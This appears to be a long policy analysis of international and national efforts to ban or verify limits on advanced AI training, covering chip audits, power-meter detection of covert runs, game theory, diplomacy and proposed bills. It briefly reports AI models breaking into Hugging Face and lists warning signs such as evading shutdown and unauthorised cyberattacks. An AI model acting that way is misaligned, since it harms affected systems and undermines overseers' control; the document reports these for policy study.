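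A rough calculation shows how uncertain this method is. If each of 1,000 insiders had a 0.1 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for about 17 years. If 30,000 people worked there and only one senior defector talked, the chance per person was about 1 in 500,000 a year. At that rate, a project with 1,000 insiders would have a 0.2 percent chance of exposure each year. The chance for an AI project is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much, because Soviet scientists could rarely travel and many knew only their own part of the work.

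### Checking what declared chips do

The Scher draft would let large data centres go on running existing models, so inspectors would have to check that these centres were not also training new models. In one approach, similar to an audit, the operator logs every job, inspectors repeat a sample to check the log, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

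A low limit would require a very precise audit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours on H100s at half speed. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of its work. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, they could leave three-quarters of it unexplained. To check jobs by repeating them, inspectors would also need access to the operator's code and models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets, and calls this "a tall order".

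Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model sends out only text. Each group of, say, 128 chips could therefore have fast internal connections and a slow connection to everything else. Engineers could probably set this up with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. But *Plan A* still calls for more work on retrofitting existing chips so that they can only run models, and on auditing that protects privacy.

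A power meter might be the least intrusive check. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or one of them lags, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a method from sonar that can follow a tone as its pitch changes. When the operator was not hiding anything, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

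They then tested eight forms of disguise. The most effective hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute readings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, an operator using this disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. The false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1 percent, so inspectors watching 1,000 honest data centres would get about one false alarm a day.

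The study's main weakness is that it used only simulated power data. The meter detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other equipment with a similar cycle can set it off. Sensors closer to the chips detect training more easily, but inspectors would rarely get that access, and the operator controls the hardware that produces the chips' own readings. Kimpson and colleagues cite a method that used such readings to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but this fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. Inspectors could learn from an external meter how busy a site was, but very little about its models.

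### Checking researchers and laboratories

If a ban also restricted research into more efficient training, inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters of chips. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers used fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the number of chips the Scher draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small in the world.

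His paper lists 28 measures, some aimed at secret projects and others at companies and chips that governments already know about. Informants, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees could begin quickly. A known AI company could also have full-time auditors, like the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every nuclear plant in the country since 1978. An AI system could read the company's code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors never saw its trade secrets. This would need more development, because someone would have to prove that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

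One of Scher's measures is for inspectors to review all training in monitored large data centres for unfamiliar methods. This could limit the damage from research they had missed, because a small secret laboratory that found a better training method would probably want to use it in a large data centre, and most of those would be monitored. The measure would not help if the laboratory also had a large data centre of its own.

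Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. Some of his measures could also do harm, because governments could use search warrants, monitoring software on researchers' computers and lie detectors to target political opponents or steal secrets. American intelligence agencies already use polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they work for screening.

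He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects it to become harder as AI systems take over research. A secret project now needs chips and rare experts, who might reveal it, but it would need only chips once AI systems could do the experts' work. In the calculation above, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 100 reduces the more hopeful estimate of the chance of discovery from 63 percent a year to about 10 percent.

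### The case that cheats would escape

Critics can point to the smuggled chips and Huawei's growing output as signs that control is already weakening. Chips that enter an unmonitored site before an agreement begins may stay there for years. A government that expected a treaty could also start diverting chips during the talks.

Governments may also refuse to open military sites to inspectors, even when the locations are known. The US National Security Agency's 65-megawatt data centre in Utah is on public maps, but no outsider knows what its computers are doing, and the agency seems very unlikely to let in Chinese inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections in which the host can cover sensitive equipment, but no member has ever demanded one. Monitors could put a meter on the power line outside the fence, although a military agency might object to that too.

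An essay in War on the Rocks argues that providing more assurance of compliance may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves some doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis of the data helps inspectors catch violations, but it also helps them learn things that the host never agreed to show.

A cheat might also divide a training run among many sites, each too small to stand out. Supporters of a ban take this seriously. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says MIRI's own draft treaty "insufficiently addressed" the threat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a prohibition would push cheats towards this kind of training, so governments might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. This is one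 reason the report recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for buildings. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, and more sites mean more staff and suppliers who might expose the project.

### Catching a large project in time

Supporters answer that an agreement can survive some cheating if inspectors find any large project before it produces a dangerous model. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard, trying to detect the loss of enough material to make a bomb. The answer is fairly strong for models near today's frontier. Satellites can reliably spot sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. Once built, a site that size would need about eight months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 1,000 would need six years.

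The case for timely detection is much weaker at the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could pass that limit in about three weeks. The limit includes a margin for error, so passing it once might not be a disaster, but the margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold in a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess at the recent rate, the 10,000-chip site could match today's frontier models in 23 days instead of eight months. The case for timely detection therefore depends partly on limits on research, which are the hardest rules to verify.

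Whether a secret project could get ahead also depends on what everyone else is doing. Under Plan A, monitored projects would continue in the open, and Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's claim that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with them. The plan's scenario gives a secret project about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research and development. The secret project would therefore have about 0.5% as much computing power for research as everyone else. Under a complete halt, the same 500,000 chips could put it in the lead, because nobody else would be making progress.

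## Whether the leading states would agree

Inspectors can only enforce a treaty that governments have joined. The United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so a ban would miss much of the work it was meant to stop unless both joined. Each government has to weigh what it would gain by continuing development, how dangerous it thinks the technology is, and what it expects the other to do.

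### A two-country example

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Two countries each choose whether to stop developing advanced AI or continue. If only one continues, it gains 10 from its lead and the other loses 10. If both continue, neither gets ahead. If either continues, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster in which each country loses 100. The table gives one country's expected result.

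| | The other stops | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 0 | −10 − 100*p* |
| It continues | 10 − 100*p* | −100*p* |

If the other country continues, a country that stops loses 10 and does not reduce the danger, so continuing is always better. If the other country stops, continuing is worth 10 − 100*p* and stopping is worth 0, so stopping is better once *p* exceeds 10 percent.

When *p* is below 10 percent, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. At *p* = 5 percent, for example, both continue and each expects to lose 5.

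Above 10 percent, they are in an assurance game. Neither wants to continue alone, but each will continue if it expects the other to, so the result depends on trust. If a country thinks the other will stop with probability *q*, stopping is better when *p* × *q* is more than 10 percent. A government that fears the technology more therefore needs less trust. At *p* = 20 percent, it needs to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will stop, and at *p* = 12 percent, more than 83 percent.

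Detection matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, where each country is tempted to cheat even if it is sure the other will comply. At *p* = 5 percent, a country that cheats without being caught expects to gain 10 − 5 = 5. Suppose inspectors who catch a country cheating halt its project before it produces a lead or a disaster, and the penalty is 5. If the chance of being caught is *d*, the expected gain from cheating is 5(1 − *d*) − 5*d*, or 5 − 10*d*, which is negative once *d* exceeds one half. With a penalty of 15, a chance above one quarter would be enough to make it negative.

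So inspectors don't have to catch every cheat, provided they act in time and somebody imposes the penalty. But a government that saw no danger in AI would expect to gain 10 by cheating undetected. The original penalty of 5 would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded two-thirds.

The example leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI. If each country also gained 5 from economic growth and better medicine by continuing, both would be better off continuing together whenever *p* was below 5 percent, and neither would want a treaty. The example also assumes that a second project adds no danger. If each project carried its own independent risk of 15 percent, a country whose rival continued would do better to stop, because that would cut the total risk from about 28 percent to 15 percent.

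Real governments also don't know *p*, and they disagree about it. The leading country gives up more by stopping than the country behind it does. Companies, armed forces and voters influence the decision, and a third country might continue. But governments can slow down in stages and respond to each other, which makes cooperation easier than if they had to choose only once.

### The Council of Europe's convention

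The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first AI treaty open to countries worldwide. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Governments began signing the convention in September 2024, and the first signatories included Britain, the European Union and the United States, then under President Biden. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and it had not met that requirement a year after it opened for signature.

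The convention would do little to restrict the development of advanced AI. It doesn't cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government can choose how to address the risks from private companies. Members must assess whether some *uses* of AI need a moratorium or ban, but each government decides for itself.

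### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have spent much longer discussing autonomous weapons. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which has 128 members and makes decisions by consensus.

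A group of government experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, its members agree that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. There is also growing support for prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest.

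Members still disagree about which weapons to cover. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on limiting the discussion to "lethal" systems, while most states wanted to drop the word because it might exclude weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, but most others thought "identify" would narrow the rules too much. Bruun and colleagues attribute these seemingly technical disputes to states' interests in exempting particular weapons. Negotiators defining superintelligence could expect the same behaviour from any government with a large AI industry.

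The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, and that delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning.

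The members gave the experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument.

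Supporters could take the talks to the General Assembly, which can decide by majority, or leave the UN altogether, as the sponsors of the landmine treaty did. They would probably get a text sooner, but without the countries that make the most advanced weapons. Supporters of an AI ban would face the same choice. Willing countries could write a strict treaty fairly quickly, but it would do little unless they could pressure the United States and China.

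### Panels, calls and summits

Most other international action on AI is voluntary. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments, companies and civil society. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes them as "mostly powerless". They cannot enforce anything, military AI is outside their remit, and their secretariat apparently depends on voluntary funding that may include money from technology companies. They can still encourage new norms, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution creating them by consensus.

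The panel may matter most through its effect on governments' estimates of *p*. Its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, published on 21 September 2026, warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). Governments that accept the same assessment have one less thing to disagree about. The dialogue has mainly brought more countries into the discussion. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Guterres said 111 of the countries at its July session in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

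The Security Council can order measures that bind every country, but on 23 September it only held a briefing. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to go further by licensing AI companies and halting work on systems that improve themselves.

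Two days earlier Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

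This call is the closest a group of governments has come to proposing an inspectorate for advanced AI. But it is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22 who endorsed it at the launch. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. The Netherlands was an early supporter, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The country has more influence over AI than its size suggests because it is home to ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing chips.

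"We can compete, cooperate or slow down," Stubb told the General Assembly. He chose cooperation and did not ask for a halt. Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

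By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had backed the Paris Call. President Emmanuel Macron argued that accepting its principles should be a condition of selling in a country's market. Exclusion could become a real penalty, since few AI companies would want to lose their European customers.

In Bridgetown, Barbados, the same day, Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. He said the aim was "Not to stop innovation or spread fear", but he also said AI should not develop faster than people's ability to control its safety.

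His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. The summit's organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the one-year deadline.

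At the summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, warned that "the horse has already bolted from the stables", an image the critics often use. She meant that power had already passed to a few companies, and concluded that governments should regulate them. She wants AI sales to be conditional on the buying country being able to cut off a model's access in an emergency.

At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, but none of these initiatives would stop a company from training a larger model. Many of the governments involved mainly want access to AI. At Bridgetown, participants asked for shared regional pools of chips so that poorer countries could build and test their own systems, Xinhua reported. These governments might join a ban that also gave them access to existing models, but they would have less reason to support one that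 only prohibited development.

### Washington

The American government opposes international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Klare (2025) in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" to govern the technology. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and said the United States was winning the race with China.

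In the example's terms, Trump's public statements imply a very low *p* and a large gain from leading. A government with those beliefs would not want a treaty even if it trusted China completely and could detect every violation. But his remarks have been mixed. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* reported that in the same speech he said the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation".

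At home Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI in general. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. He called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. These measures could help outsiders learn what the companies are doing, which a future agreement would need, but they do not limit what anyone trains.

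Some members of Congress want much more. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence when she reposted an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, about losing control of AI.

### Beijing

China sounds more favourable to international rules. Xi Jinping said in the summer of 2026 that AI should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China has also worked with developing countries at the UN, where it sponsored a 2024 resolution on helping them build AI capacity.

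These positions don't amount to support for a ban. Chatham House notes that China's UN diplomacy stresses strict sovereignty and non-interference, and inspections of Chinese data centres would test both principles. China may also have only a narrow prohibition in mind, judging by its record on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it said it wanted to prohibit the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its diplomats made clear that this would not cover developing them.

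China may also support restraint partly because it is behind. A halt would preserve the American lead but keep it from growing. Outsiders cannot tell whether China would accept a verified limit, because the United States has not offered one.

### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments do talk about AI. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. They met again in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides were to meet for the dialogue by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

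Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the announcement was one of eight points of agreement, alongside a $30 billion arrangement to cut tariffs. Because AI is one item in a larger bargain, a trade dispute could end the talks, but the two governments could also exchange concessions on AI for concessions on something else.

Even a channel for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other would be hard to build. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to share. An obvious example would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks this modest step may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. China is near enough to the frontier to believe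 it can catch up, so it is reluctant to stop.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If officials from both countries tested models in similar ways and compared results, they might come closer to agreeing on how dangerous the models are.

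Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Biden and Xi had done slightly better in November 2024, when both governments published a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

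Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Yet Trump said after the meeting that both he and Xi wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His objection to "globalist" schemes may therefore not extend to a deal between two governments, the kind that the Scher draft and Plan A propose.

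### What a halt would cost

A ban would be expensive for both governments. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, and ordinary pension funds hold its shares. The economist Jason Furman calculated that, without investment in software and information-processing equipment, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the economy's dependence on AI, since some of the money would have gone elsewhere and much of the equipment was imported. But a president who halted large training runs would risk being blamed for a fall in the stock market.

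China has made similar bets. A government plan from August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Existing models could support much of that adoption, so a ban that still allowed them would harm China less than a general move away from AI. The same is true of American businesses that use AI, though much less so of the companies that sell it.

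Those companies disagree about slowing down. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported that Altman and Elon Musk said in September that development needed to slow, while Mark Zuckerberg answered that each company should ensure its own technology was safe. A company that fears being overtaken may welcome a limit that also binds its rivals, since it could spend less on the next model without losing customers. Investors who paid for the next model would like such a limit less. In 2025 technology investors and executives launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

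### What the public wants

Voters in many countries are uneasy about AI. When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. In the United States, 50 percent were more concerned. A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 70 percent of respondents thought AI needed regulation.

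Fewer surveys cover a ban. YouGov found in January 2025 that 60 percent of British adults would support outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants such a law, commissioned the poll. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, Americans had to choose between rules and speed. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

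A poll whose sponsor leans the opposite way got a fairly similar answer, so public support for slower development is probably real, at least in the United States and Britain. But neither poll asked whether people would accept a fall in their pensions or a halt that China might break. People who favour a law may also still vote on other issues.

The Chinese public appears to view AI much more favorably than the American public does. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population, and people there may be careful about what they tell pollsters. Still, there is little sign of public pressure on Beijing to stop AI development, and the Chinese government would find such pressure easier to ignore than the American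 government would.

### Whether refusal lasts

Governments have refused some arms treaties for decades, which supports critics who think the leading states will never agree, but they have also reversed firm positions. The United States has declined to ratify the nuclear test-ban treaty for thirty years and has stayed out of the landmine treaty for almost as long. China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for more than two decades, then joined it in 1992. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with it that eliminated a class of missiles and let inspectors into both countries.

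American policy on AI has changed quickly too. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. Eighteen months later, in the Security Council, Kratsios rejected global governance. Britain has moved the other way. It declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but in September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for "a single set of global principles and standards". These changes suggest that governments that refuse an agreement now might accept one later, but they also give other governments reason to doubt that the United States would keep to an agreement after its next election.

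The historical reversals are less encouraging given what each country kept. China had already built its own bombs when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev kept thousands of other warheads. A government that followed China's example would accept a ban on superintelligence only after building a superintelligence of its own.

Fear has sometimes brought governments to an agreement sooner. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had argued over nuclear tests for years. In August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, they signed a treaty that banned most tests but still allowed them underground. AI incidents can also push governments to act, as the Hugging Face break-in did when it helped prompt the Finnish and Norwegian call. A worse incident might push the United States and China towards an agreement,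 or it might convince each of them that it needed stronger AI for its own defence.

A temporary refusal can also defeat a ban. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If his successor opened talks immediately and they went as fast as those on the ABM Treaty, an agreement would take effect around the end of 2031. By then, even at the slowest published rate of improvement, the Scher draft's upper limit would no longer stop anyone from training a model as capable as today's best.

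## What one country can prohibit on its own

A country can ban advanced AI development without a treaty, so a legislature that acted now could have a ban in force years before 2031. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, amid fears of AI systems escaping human control. Neither bill has become law.

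### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on other advanced AI. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

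The first definition is wider than the usual one because a system only has to match people. A lawyer could argue that today's best models already do. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

A bill planned by US Democrats would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding superintelligence, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. It would also ban systems that show certain warning signs, such as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or improving themselves recursively. Read literally, this could make some existing models illegal, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. But the summary suggests that a new federal agency would instead supervise the removal of such models' dangerous capabilities.

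That agency, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, would also decide when the moratorium ends. Until it had safety rules and a review process, nobody could develop systems using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, so the leading companies would have to shrink theirs at least tenfold. They could still use more than the estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. And if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling tenfold a year, then after about a year a company could match a 10²⁶ model without crossing the threshold.

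Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", in which they are forcibly dissolved and their assets seized. HK01 reports that employees without decision-making power could be barred from the industry for ten years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

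Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. They will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the chance of a hearing, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support the bill would get. President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

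Voters also passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres in November. Landes cautions that these voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, so the results are weak evidence about support for a ban.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower proposal with sponsors in both parties, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would also require companies to build the technical means to comply.

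### The Sobel bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his bill on 8 September under a procedure that lets a backbencher argue briefly for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The details below come from the group's May 2026 draft, and Parliament's version may differ.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence, so a highly intelligent system without that ability would be legal. But nobody could safely test whether a system can defeat an army, and "circumvent" might cover a hacking tool that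 the police cannot stop.

In practice the draft relies on what it calls precursors. Ministers would have to list four skills to watch: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Anyone who intentionally developed superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, would commit a crime. Work designed to materially improve one of the four skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If a company trained a better programming model that also turned out much better at hacking, the court would presume a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would not have gone ahead.

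This could affect much ordinary AI development, because a model that finds bugs more reliably also finds more ways to break into other people's computers. The draft separately prohibits substantially automating AI research without human approval of each major stage.

The draft sets no fixed compute threshold. Ministers could require chip owners and cloud companies to record who uses their computing power and for what. Inspectors could enter business premises and test any AI system they found. The rules would also bind the government's own AI projects. Britain's AI Security Institute currently evaluates companies' models only voluntarily, as Browne complains in his RUSI essay.

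An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would have to order the destruction of the forbidden model and, in most cases, the code and hardware behind it. The home secretary would have a legal duty to seek a worldwide ban and to convene a ministerial meeting at least every six months.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). His government said the bill was not the right approach, though it is considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Commons scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's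 *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Sobel has stressed that the bill will make ministers confront the threat.

Burnham has since moved closer to Sobel's diagnosis. On 30 November he told MPs that AI that builds better models without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four proposed guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public confidence that AI is a force for good. None of them is a ban on the self-improvement that worries him.

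### Laws that restrict without banning

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but does not prohibit any level of capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure its weights and report serious incidents.

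The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests and order a developer to fix a model, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. But withdrawing a model does not require anyone to delete its weights, and the Act mostly does not regulate research and development before release, so an American company could keep a model out of Europe and train its successor at home.

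California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires less. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that followed its own plan and reported honestly could release a dangerous model without breaking this law.

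| Law | What triggers it | What the government could stop | Largest penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, warning signs, or 10²⁵ operations | Development | 20 years in prison; dissolution | In committee |
| Sobel bill (ControlAI draft) | Power to disempower the state, or precursors | Development in Britain | Life in prison; 10% of turnover or £18 million | Not law |
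| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Supply in the EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
| California's act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing directly | $1 million per violation | In force |

### Switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government can restrict access to AI models without a new law. In June 2026, an export order aimed only at foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone for several weeks.

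Export law lets the US government act quickly. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, without public consultation. In August 2022, it told Nvidia by letter that exporting A100 and H100 chips to China required a licence, effective immediately.

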